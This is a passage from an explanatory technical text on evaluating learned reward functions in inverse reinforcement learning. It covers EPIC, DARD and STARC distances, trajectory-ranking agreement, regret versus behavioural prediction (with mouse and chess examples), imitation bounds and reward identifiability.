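### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret:

Regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K accounts for poor coverage. If, at some timestep, one of the two optimal policies makes a transition 50 times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, K must be at least 50. Unlike scoring a trained policy, the bound gives a guarantee for any environment with the same states and actions, provided the coverage is adequate there.

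The bound is too loose to estimate regret. For the reward with a penalty of 1, the bound under uniform coverage is above 3,000, while the actual regret is 2.29. The bound does establish that regret must shrink to 0 as the distance does.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance is useful in practice, using the maze task where they had trained fresh policies on AIRL's rewards. They learned rewards from synthetic data by four methods and compared each reward's distance from the true one with the returns of fresh policies trained on it. They also built a misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The returns below are measured with the true reward, so higher is better.

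| Reward | EPIC, random policy's moves | EPIC, expert's moves | EPIC, both mixed | Return, same maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
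| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

(Versions of the paper differ on AIRL's returns. In this one, the reward on states and actions fails even in the original maze.)

The distance separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones under all three coverage distributions. But with only four learned rewards in two widely separated groups, the experiment can't show whether EPIC also ranks rewards of similar quality. Mirage appears nearly perfect on the random policy's moves and on the expert's, because neither policy often visits the false prize, and its flaw shows up only under the mixture. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

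*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a larger and less favourable test. It measured EPIC distances for rewards written by four language-model systems on 14 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per system and task. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the written rewards clearly resembled the benchmark's own. But closeness did not predict how well the trained policies scored. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the others.

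The sampled transitions came only from competent policies, although Gleave and colleagues advise broader coverage, and the rewards all lay in a limited range. A more basic reason may be that designers often add shaping to make a task easier to learn, and EPIC is designed to ignore it. Two rewards at distance 0 can therefore produce very different policies after the same million steps of training.

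### DARD and impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form includes moves that can't happen, such as a jump from the top left corner straight to the food. A reward written as a formula gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network trained on real walks may give a meaningless one, because its training data contained no such jumps.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's steps, but where EPIC draws next states from anywhere, DARD uses a model of the environment to draw states that the agent could reach from s or s′. One term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

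In one test, Wulfe and colleagues used a task where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible move and returned random noise on impossible moves. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00 under DARD. Under EPIC the distance was 0.64, even though a policy trained on the constructed reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

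Learned rewards showed the same problem. On a simulated robot arm, a reward fitted by regression led to a return of 82.3, and one fitted to preferences led to only 32.8. Yet the EPIC distance to the true reward, measured on a random policy's moves, was smaller for the preference reward (0.165) than for the regression reward (0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences gave little indication of how much worse the preference reward's policy would be.

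DARD assumes that the environment will work the same way when the agent is deployed, so it lacks EPIC's robustness to changes in the environment. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unreliable where neighbouring moves have almost identical rewards, as in robot tasks with very short time steps. There, small errors in the learned reward outweigh the real differences.

### STARC and the two-sided guarantee

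Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when the possible regret is small. Each of their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics canonicalises both rewards, divides each by its size, and takes an ordinary distance between the results.

STARC's canonical form removes one more harmless difference besides shaping. Suppose a slippery move lands the mouse on the food half the time and on an empty square otherwise. Paying 10 for the food and 0 for the empty square, or 5 for either, gives every policy the same expected return. One canonical form that ignores this difference is

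c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γ V^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

Here π is any fixed policy, such as moving at random, V^π(s) is its expected return from state s under the reward R, and S′ is drawn from the environment's own transitions. The formula measures how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout.

Skalse and colleagues prove a bound in each direction. Let V be the expected return under the true reward and d the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards. If policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the learned reward, then

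V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ U × (max V − min V) × d

The left side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂, and max V − min V is the full range of returns available. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least L × (max V − min V) × d, where U and L are positive constants. A small distance therefore rules out a large relative loss, and a large distance means that some apparent improvement would substantially lower the true return. Any other measure with both guarantees can differ from a STARC metric only by constant factors.

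These bounds cover all policies, not only optimal ones. Suppose the mouse steps back and forth once before taking the detour, for a return of 5.90. Under the true penalty of 4, this is better than wading, which returns 5. Under an inferred penalty of 2, wading returns 7 and is better. The detour is the best route under both rewards, but their STARC distance is above 0 because it equals 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

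Skalse and colleagues raise several objections to the earlier measures:

- EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly equal returns. A policy can then lose almost everything there was to gain while EPIC's distance stays small.
- EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so it has no lower bound on regret.
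- DARD has no proven regret bound. Its transformation is not a form of potential shaping, so it may change which policies come out best.
- DARD still depends on some impossible moves. In a loop of three states where every action leads to the next state, two rewards that differ only on impossible moves can have a positive DARD distance, although no policy can do better than any other.

Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because actions have no effect in some environments. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance, so a researcher has to measure the distance again for each new environment.

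Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric most like them, a moderate improvement. The choice of norm (the formula for measuring size and distance) can matter far more. With a poor choice, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

Reward distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. Sampling noise inflated all the estimates, so only the order of the rewards was informative.

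Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's best versions need value functions, which can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison was meant to avoid. They also show that EPIC becomes less reliable when data are sparse. In an example with eight states, they applied random shaping to a constant reward, so the canonical value should always have been 0. It was 0 when every transition was sampled, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. DARD and their own measure, SRRD, varied less. Missing transitions are normal. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

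### Comparing rankings of trajectories

A simpler approach is to collect some trajectories (complete records of behaviour), rank them by return under each reward, and count how often the rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call this the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When there are no ties, it is

(agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

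The mouse's detour, dawdling detour and wade have true returns of 7.29, 5.90 and 5. With an inferred penalty of 2, the wade's return rises to 7, above the dawdling detour's, so two pairs keep their true order, one is reversed, and the coefficient is 0.33. With a penalty of 1, the wade ranks first and the coefficient is −0.33. Potential shaping does not change the coefficient if the trajectories being compared start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

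Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used this coefficient to test EARS, a method that learns a reward from preferences about imagined trajectories. The tasks were setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, dosing insulin and controlling motorway traffic. They ranked 500 trajectories saved while a policy was learning from the true reward. They trained no policies on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators is computationally demanding and finding an optimal policy is intractable.

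In the insulin task, one of the true rewards put health risks first. A language model that wrote a reward directly from a realistic description of the goal scored 0.27 (standard error 0.29), while EARS scored 0.85 (standard error 0.10) from the same description. Both scores are averages of three runs.

The coefficient gives every disagreement equal weight, which can hide an important one. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67.

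The measured distance also depends on the choice of trajectories. Policies trained on the true reward have no incentive to visit a place like the false prize in Mirage, so their trajectories may not show that a learned reward overvalues it.

### Low error with high regret

The same weakness affects the most common check in machine learning, a model's average error on test data. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, in which a learned reward has low error on the data but a policy trained on that reward has high regret. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions that allow the mismatch.

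The mouse's board shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a learned reward is right about everything except the puddle, and a machine trained on it wades if the learned puddle penalty is too low by more than 2.29. The expected error is the error on the puddle times the share of moves in the data that enter it. The machine will therefore wade at an expected error just over 0.023 if that share is one in 100, and just over 0.00023 if it is one in 10,000. The regret is 2.29 in both cases. Whatever expected error a researcher is willing to accept, this failure is possible if the data contain few enough wades, and a mouse that avoids water produces such data.

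Suppose instead that the data is fixed and every possible move makes up at least a share p of it. If the expected error is ε, the reward for any single move is wrong by at most ε / p. The return of any policy is then wrong by at most ε / (p(1 − γ)), and the regret is at most twice that. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an expected error of 0.0001 keeps the regret at or below 0.2. How low the error must be depends on how rare the rarest move is in the data, so a test score alone can't show whether the error is low enough.

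Training on the learned reward exposes the error. A move that accounted for one in 10,000 moves in the data makes up half the moves of a machine that wades. EPIC's bound reflects the same problem in its constant K, which would have to be at least 10,000 here.

One common precaution is to penalise a policy for straying from a trusted one, as developers do when they train language models on human preferences. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist even with this penalty.

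### What the measures have in common

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare a learned reward with a reference, normally the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends such distances for datasets that include true rewards. No such reference exists for a living mouse. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reference learned from a much larger set of human data, but the measured distance is then only as reliable as that reference.

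Ranking agreement does not require a true reward, because a person can rank the trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues tested its usefulness by asking 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the functions alone and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's ranking-agreement coefficient. However, the study took its "expert" ranking from the task's own score, so it did not test how reliably people rank trajectories.

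A benchmark's official reward can also be a poor reference. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Two of the paper's authors rated the videos and thought all nine policies looked unnatural.

These measures are also meant to treat two rewards as equal if they put all policies in the same order. STARC does this exactly for a given environment, and the others are at least unaffected by rescaling and, under the conditions above, by shaping. That makes sense when the reward is used to train a machine, but scale matters when it is used to predict what a noisily optimal mouse will do. With β = 1, the true reward gives a 9% chance that the mouse steps into the water from its starting position. Doubling the reward lowers that chance to 1%, even though the distance between the two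 rewards is 0.

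## Why low regret does not show that behaviour is predicted

Doubling the learned reward doesn't change regret either, because the best route stays the same. Even when the learned reward is exactly right, including its scale, a policy can have low regret and still fail to predict the agent's actions, because regret depends only on how much return the policy collects.

### Two routes of equal worth

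Suppose a mouse can reach its food by a left or a right route, each with a return of 10. It goes left 90% of the time, perhaps only because it learned that route first. A machine that always goes right also gets 10, so it has no regret, but it predicts the mouse's choice correctly only 10% of the time. Every policy that picks one of the two routes has zero regret, so any reward would pass a regret test.

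Recovering the true reward wouldn't help either. Under noisily optimal choice, two actions of equal value get equal probability whatever β is, so the forecast is 50% for each route. A common score for such forecasts is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action taken. Lower is better:

- Even forecast: −ln 0.5 = 0.693
- Forecast of 90% left: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

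The second figure is the lowest expected log loss possible without a further clue about when the mouse goes right. Someone who counted the mouse's past choices would come close to it. The reward-based forecast correctly represents exactly what the mouse wants, but it doesn't correctly predict how the mouse chooses between equally good options.

### A habit of taking the worse route

Now suppose the left route is worth 10 and the right route 9, but the mouse goes right 70% of the time out of habit. One algorithm learns the true reward, and another learns a reward with the two values swapped. The log losses below come from a model of noisily optimal choice with β = 1.

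| Learned reward (left, right) | Best route under it | Regret | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True (10, 9) | left | 0 | 30% | 1.013 |
| Swapped (9, 10) | right | 1 | 70% | 0.613 |

The two tests rank the rewards in opposite orders. The true reward predicts worse than a coin flip, which would have a log loss of 0.693. Tuning β can't make it predict better than a coin flip, because any β above zero gives the better route more than half the probability. Its log loss is lowest when β is zero, where its predictions are the same as a coin flip's.

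A mouse that keeps going right may do so out of habit, or because it likes what is there, in which case the swapped reward is the true one. In a simulation, the programmer settles this by writing the reward and the habit separately. With a living mouse, the two explanations predict different choices in a setting where the habit doesn't apply. Suppose the routes differ only in the food at the end, and a researcher puts the same foods at the ends of two unfamiliar corridors. If the mouse chooses noisily with β = 1, it takes the better food 73% of the time. The log loss of the true reward then falls to 0.582, and that of the swapped reward rises to 1.044.

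### Three equal paths

Two researchers can agree on the reward and still predict different behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Their paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes three paths from A to B that all bring the same reward. At A, the driver chooses between path 3, which goes straight to B, and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2.

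An action-level model applies noisy choice at each junction. The two roads at A are equally good, so each gets 50%, and the fork then splits its half into 25% for path 1 and 25% for path 2. A path-level model, which Ziebart and colleagues propose, compares whole paths instead:

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Σ exp(reward of each path)

This gives each path a probability of one third. The action-level model can produce the same probabilities if the value of a road includes a bonus for keeping options open. With β = 1 and each path worth 10, a bonus of ln 2 gives the road that forks a weight of exp(10 + ln 2). This is twice the weight of path 3, so the road that forks gets two thirds of the probability.

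All three paths have zero regret, so log loss can show which model is right but regret can't. If drivers use the three paths equally, the path-level forecast has a log loss of 1.099 and the action-level forecast 1.155. If drivers instead choose each road at a junction with equal probability, the path-level forecast still has a log loss of 1.099, but the action-level forecast's falls to 1.040.

Ziebart and colleagues object that in an action-level model the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable. For example, suppose path 3 has a reward of 9.5 and the other two have 10. The action-level model gives path 3 a probability of 38% and the two better paths 31% each. The path-level model gives path 3 only 23% and the others 38% each. The action-level result is odd for a driver who compares complete routes before setting off, but it may be quite accurate for one who decides at each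 junction, and we would need data on drivers to know which kind is more common.

### Chess, where the goal is known

Chess provides a large, real example to set beside these small, invented ones, because its aim is known and computer programs play it far better than people do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took games from Lichess and measured how often a program picked the move that the human had played. They built a test set of roughly 500,000 positions for each of nine bands of player ratings.

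Stockfish was the reigning computer chess champion, and its search depth sets how far ahead it looks. Leela learned by playing against itself. Maia, the paper's own model, uses a network like Leela's but was trained on human games to predict the next human move. The figures are for players rated around 1900, the rating band where each of these models did best.

| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---:|
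| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Playing strength helps somewhat, since the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela predicted these players better than the weaker ones. But Stockfish did worse at depth 5 than at depth 1, and depths 11 to 15 were almost equally accurate despite clear differences in strength. At every depth, Stockfish matched strong players more often than weak ones, so weakening it didn't make it resemble weak players. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead, as strong engines do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

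In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) have since used one network design both to predict human moves and to play strongly. A model trained on human games matched 57.1% of human moves on a different test set. Another, trained on Leela's games against itself, added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals. That is true of the design, but each goal still needed its own training data and trained model.

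Chess doesn't isolate habit as the mouse example does. Much of the gap between people and engines presumably comes from people's limited ability to calculate, and some players may care about a quick or entertaining game as well as winning. The source of the gap doesn't matter for prediction, because a model that leaves out any of these factors will get moves wrong.

### What good prediction guarantees

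However, if a model predicts an agent's behaviour well enough in an environment, a machine that acts on those predictions is guaranteed to earn nearly as much reward there as the agent does.

Let p be the agent's policy and q the policy of a machine that draws its actions from the model's forecasts. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, derives a discounted version, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version for runs of fixed length in the form most useful here. Combining the two:

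V(p) − V(q) = 1 / (1 − γ) × E[ Σ (p(a | s) − q(a | s)) Q(s, a) ]

The sum covers the actions in state s, and E averages over the states the agent visits, weighting earlier visits more. Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following q rather than the best policy.

Suppose the agent controls the first n steps of a run and the machine controls the rest. When n = 0, the return is V(q), and as n grows, the return approaches V(p). Increasing n by one changes the return by the bracketed sum at the state reached after n steps, multiplied by γⁿ. These weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ).

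The bound then takes three steps:

1. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, every return, and so every Q, lies between 0 and Rmax / (1 − γ).
2. Let d be the total variation distance between p and q, which is the amount of probability one must move between actions to turn one policy into the other. If it is at most d in every state, the bracketed sum is at most d × Rmax / (1 − γ) in size.
3. The lemma multiplies this by another 1 / (1 − γ), so

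|V(p) − V(q)| ≤ Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.9 and d at 0.01, the machine's return is within 1 of the agent's, on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap can be nearly that large. Suppose the agent walks along a ledge and receives a reward of 1 per step, while the machine steps off with probability 0.01 at each step and gets no reward from then on. The agent's return is 10 and the machine's is 9.08. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears twice because a mistake can lose all the reward that would have followed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses the same lemma to analyse behavioural cloning and notes that the squared factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

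Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove a version for log loss. Let ε be the model's excess log loss, meaning its log loss minus the lowest attainable, averaged over the states the agent visits. For the even forecast of the mouse with two equal routes, ε is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Their bound is

V(p) − V(q) ≤ 2√2 × Rmax × √ε / (1 − γ)²

This version requires forecasts to be good only on average and only where the agent goes, which recordings of the agent can test. But it is far too strict to certify a real system. With γ at 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the excess log loss must be below about a billionth to keep the loss below 1 out of a possible 100.

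The requirement can be milder for whole runs. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound of H × √(K / 2) for runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where K is the excess log loss added up over the run. If a run has 100 steps and an excess of 0.0001 at each, K is 0.01 and the bound is 7.1 out of a possible 100. The bound is multiplied by H only because H is the largest possible total reward, so if the only reward is 1 at the end of the run, the same argument gives a bound of 0.07. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a condition of this kind to show that longer tasks do not always require more demonstrations.

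Predicting behaviour moderately well does little to guarantee low regret when a few mistakes can greatly reduce the return, as moves into the wind do in the sailing task that Ratia and colleagues used.

The guarantee also holds for every reward in the allowed range at once, so it doesn't depend on having learned a reward and covers a behavioural clone too. It applies only to the environment in which the forecasts are good.

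Low regret does not imply that two policies are close. In the example with two equal routes, the agent and the machine that always goes right have identical returns, but the distance between their policies is 0.9.

The bound also compares the machine with the agent, not with the best policy. In the habit example, the mouse's average return is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3. A machine that copies the mouse perfectly also earns 9.3, so its regret is 0.7. A machine that always goes left earns 10 and has zero regret, but it mispredicts the mouse on 70% of walks. Engineers often want a machine to improve on the agent in this way. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, point out that reinforcement learning on recorded data can find good policies even when the recorded behaviour is poor, whereas imitation does not improve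 on the demonstrator.

### What a predictive test needs

To show that a learned reward predicts an agent's behaviour, a test needs real behaviour from that agent, a score that rewards honest probabilities, a comparison with models that use no reward, a separate fit for each individual, and a change of conditions.

Tests on a simulated agent can only show whether a method works when the method's behavioural model is right, or wrong in a way the experimenter chose. For a real agent, Arora and Doshi describe withholding some of the demonstrations and comparing the learned policy's output with the actions recorded in them, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

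Accuracy alone is a poor score for this. For the mouse that goes left 90% of the time, forecasts of 51%, 90% and 99% for the left route are equally accurate because all three favour that route. Log loss is lowest for the 90% forecast, at 0.325, compared with 0.677 for 51% and 0.470 for 99%. This is because log loss is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

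Accuracy can also favour the wrong model. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) imitates 16 historical world champions and argues that move accuracy penalises the natural variation in human play. Adding search to its models lowered their accuracy but brought their overall distribution of moves closer to the players'. However, comparing distributions is a better test of style than of single decisions, because a model can play the right mix of moves in the wrong positions.

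A score such as matching 57.1% of human moves is hard to judge on its own, because nobody knows how predictable chess players are, and 100% certainly can't be reached. The useful comparison is with a model that predicts actions directly. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a very simple model of this kind, which learns common sequences of moves for each of seven skill groups and never calculates which move is best. If a reward-based model can't predict moves better than a model like this, its reward has added nothing to the prediction.

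A direct model can also use information that a reward on the current state leaves out. A complete chess position, including details such as castling rights, contains everything needed to choose the best move. Yet Monroe and colleagues found that their model predicted human moves substantially better when it was also given the previous seven positions. They suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses, so earlier moves help to predict later ones.

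A model can fit a group without fitting any individual in it. If one mouse always goes left and another always goes right, a model fitted to both forecasts 50% for each route, which matches the pair's overall behaviour but is no better than a coin toss for either mouse. In chess, the obstacle to fitting individuals has been a lack of data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that earlier individual models needed 5,000 games from a player, and 99% of Lichess users have played fewer. Their method first adapts a model to players with long records, then starts each new player's model from that of a similar player. With 20 games per player, it raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. This modest gain suggests either that most of what is predictable is common to players of similar skill or that 20 games are too few to learn much about a person's style.

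The change of conditions is the hardest part of the test to arrange, and it matters most for a claim about rewards. While conditions stay the same and data are plentiful, counting the mouse's past choices predicts its behaviour about as well as anything can. A learned reward should predict better than those counts in unfamiliar corridors, where they no longer apply. A fair test therefore fits all the models before the change, then scores them, without refitting, on how well they predict what the agent does afterwards.

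### When regret is the right measure

Many engineers would reply that they don't need to predict behaviour, because they want a machine that does something useful. Abbeel and Ng point out that a machine that copied an expert's exact path along a motorway would fail, because the traffic is different each time.

Sometimes the goal does not require predicting the demonstrator. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a robot that learns what a person wants and then acts for them, and it uses regret as the primary measure. One of its experiments compares a person who simply maximises reward while demonstrating with a person who chooses demonstrations to inform the robot. The second person might exaggerate or take a detour to make a point, and a robot that later copied the detour would have misunderstood what the person wanted. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*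 (2026) similarly distinguishes IRL from reward models that score how far a task has advanced, which can be used to evaluate a machine without requiring it to behave like the demonstrator.

Low regret is enough, even if the learned reward doesn't predict behaviour, when the machine acts alone, someone can judge the results by the right reward, and the test covers the conditions in which the machine will work. For example, a robot that sorts parcels doesn't need to predict which hand its teacher would have used.

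A machine needs to predict behaviour when its success depends on what a person or animal does next, as when a car merges in front of another driver. Suppose a mouse takes the worse of two routes 70% of the time out of habit, and a machine earns 1 each time it opens a gate on the route the mouse is about to take. A machine that assumes the mouse will take the better route succeeds 30% of the time, while one that forecasts the habit succeeds 70% of the time. The first machine therefore has a regret of 0.4, even though it knows exactly what the mouse wants.

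## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

Longer recordings of an agent reduce the random error in the reward a researcher infers from them, but even unlimited recordings can't distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. Most of the mathematics on this question therefore assumes that the researcher knows the agent's policy exactly, and derives which rewards could have produced it.

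### All the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write π(s) for the action the agent takes in state s. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

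Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P gives the transition probabilities, V(s′) is the expected return of following the policy from s′, and the sums run over next states. The average V(s′) after the agent's action must be at least as high as after any other action. Each V(s′) is a weighted sum of rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality in the rewards.

Suppose the mouse's reward depends only on the value of the food, F, and the puddle's penalty, c. The detour is then optimal whenever F ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0.171 F. This holds for F = 10 and c = 4, and for F = 20 and c = 8. It also holds for F = 0 and c = 1, which describe a mouse that dislikes water and has no interest in food. If F and c are both 0, the mouse cares about nothing, so every policy is optimal, including the detour. No recording of an optimal agent can rule out this all-zero reward, which The Gradient's *Learning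 from humans* calls "silly".

Ng and Russell addressed this by picking, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This rule excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about the mouse. The detour's advantage over wading grows with the penalty, so on this board the rule alone would give the largest penalty the researcher allows.

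### Liking the door or liking the cheese

A noisily optimal agent gives more away, because the probabilities of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the version in which the agent gets a bonus for spreading its choices. They prove that its reward is still far from determined. Take any policy π, and let v be any function that gives each state a number. Then the reward

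R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, and v(s) is the agent's expected return from s, bonus included. The last two terms are a form of potential shaping.

The mouse's board has twelve possible moves from five squares (the run ends at the sixth), so there are twelve unknown rewards. The probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the mouse's behaviour gives only seven independent observations and leaves one free number, v, per square. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward describes a mouse that never looks ahead and likes each move in proportion to the logarithm of its probability. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

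The trouble is that an action's value mixes what the agent gets now with what it expects later. Suppose a mouse can eat a crumb worth 3 or go through a door to a room with cheese. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it chooses the door 82% of the time. A researcher who knows the value of the crumb can deduce that

door + 0.9 × cheese = 4.5

The cheese may be worth 5 and the door 0, or the cheese 0 and the door 4.5. If a second mouse with the same tastes but less patience (γ = 0.5) chooses the door only 38% of the time, then door + 0.5 × cheese = 2.5. Subtracting this from the first mouse's equation shows that the cheese is worth 5 and the door 0.

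Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies usually determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which would not change their behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a computable test for "sufficiently different". The two policies yield a system of linear equations with two unknowns for each of the n states, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2n − 1.

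Observing a single agent with a deadline can be enough to determine its reward. When the mouse has only one move left, it can't reach the cheese, so its choice depends only on the door. With two moves left, its choice also depends on the cheese. Cao and colleagues prove that such behaviour determines the reward if the reward stays the same over time, the researcher knows what the agent gets at the deadline, and the agent's actions lead to a wide enough variety of paths.

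Varying the environment also helps when the agent never makes mistakes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the experimenter rebuild the maze between observations. If the experimenter can build any maze, observing the agent in a few well-chosen ones leaves only the reward's scale and an added constant undetermined. If only some mazes are possible, picking the most informative one at each step reveals nearly as much about the reward as possible.

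These results assume perfect knowledge of a policy, but real estimates contain errors. In the cheese example, an error of 0.1 in one of the two measured totals shifts the estimated value of the cheese by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the mice had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, the same error would shift it by 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The researcher also has to know β and both discount factors, and has to be right that the two mice share the same tastes, and with living animals each of these is itself a hypothesis.

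### When no second environment is available

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) works out the remaining ambiguity for each of the most common behavioural models. He notes that this ambiguity matters much less for imitating an agent than for understanding one.

Observed behaviour settles some predictions but not others. As long as nothing changes, the door-lover and the cheese-lover fit the first mouse's behaviour equally well. If the researcher removes the cheese, the door-lover still chooses the door 82% of the time and the cheese-lover about 5%. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort methods by how they choose a policy for the new setting. Some use an arbitrary reward that fits the observed behaviour, which often fails in experiments.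 Others guard against the worst case among the rewards that fit, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. Bayesian methods average over the rewards that fit.

Averaging requires a prior, a set of weights given to the rewards before any data is seen. Equal weights for all rewards between −1 and 1 favour some policies before anyone has observed the agent, because some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli construct a prior that treats policies evenly and derive a formula for the average of the rewards that fit. Planning with that average is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it can't show whether the mouse would go through the door if it got nothing for doing so.

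### A rational mouse, an anti-rational mouse and an indifferent one

The discussion so far has assumed that the researcher knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model the agent's behaviour with a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The researcher knows the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

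Any reward whatever can be part of such a split, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Three mice that all take the detour show how different the splits can be:

| Mouse | What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | food 10, puddle −4 | the plan with the highest return |
| Anti-rational | food −10, puddle 4 | the plan with the lowest return |
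| Indifferent | nothing | the detour, whatever the reward |

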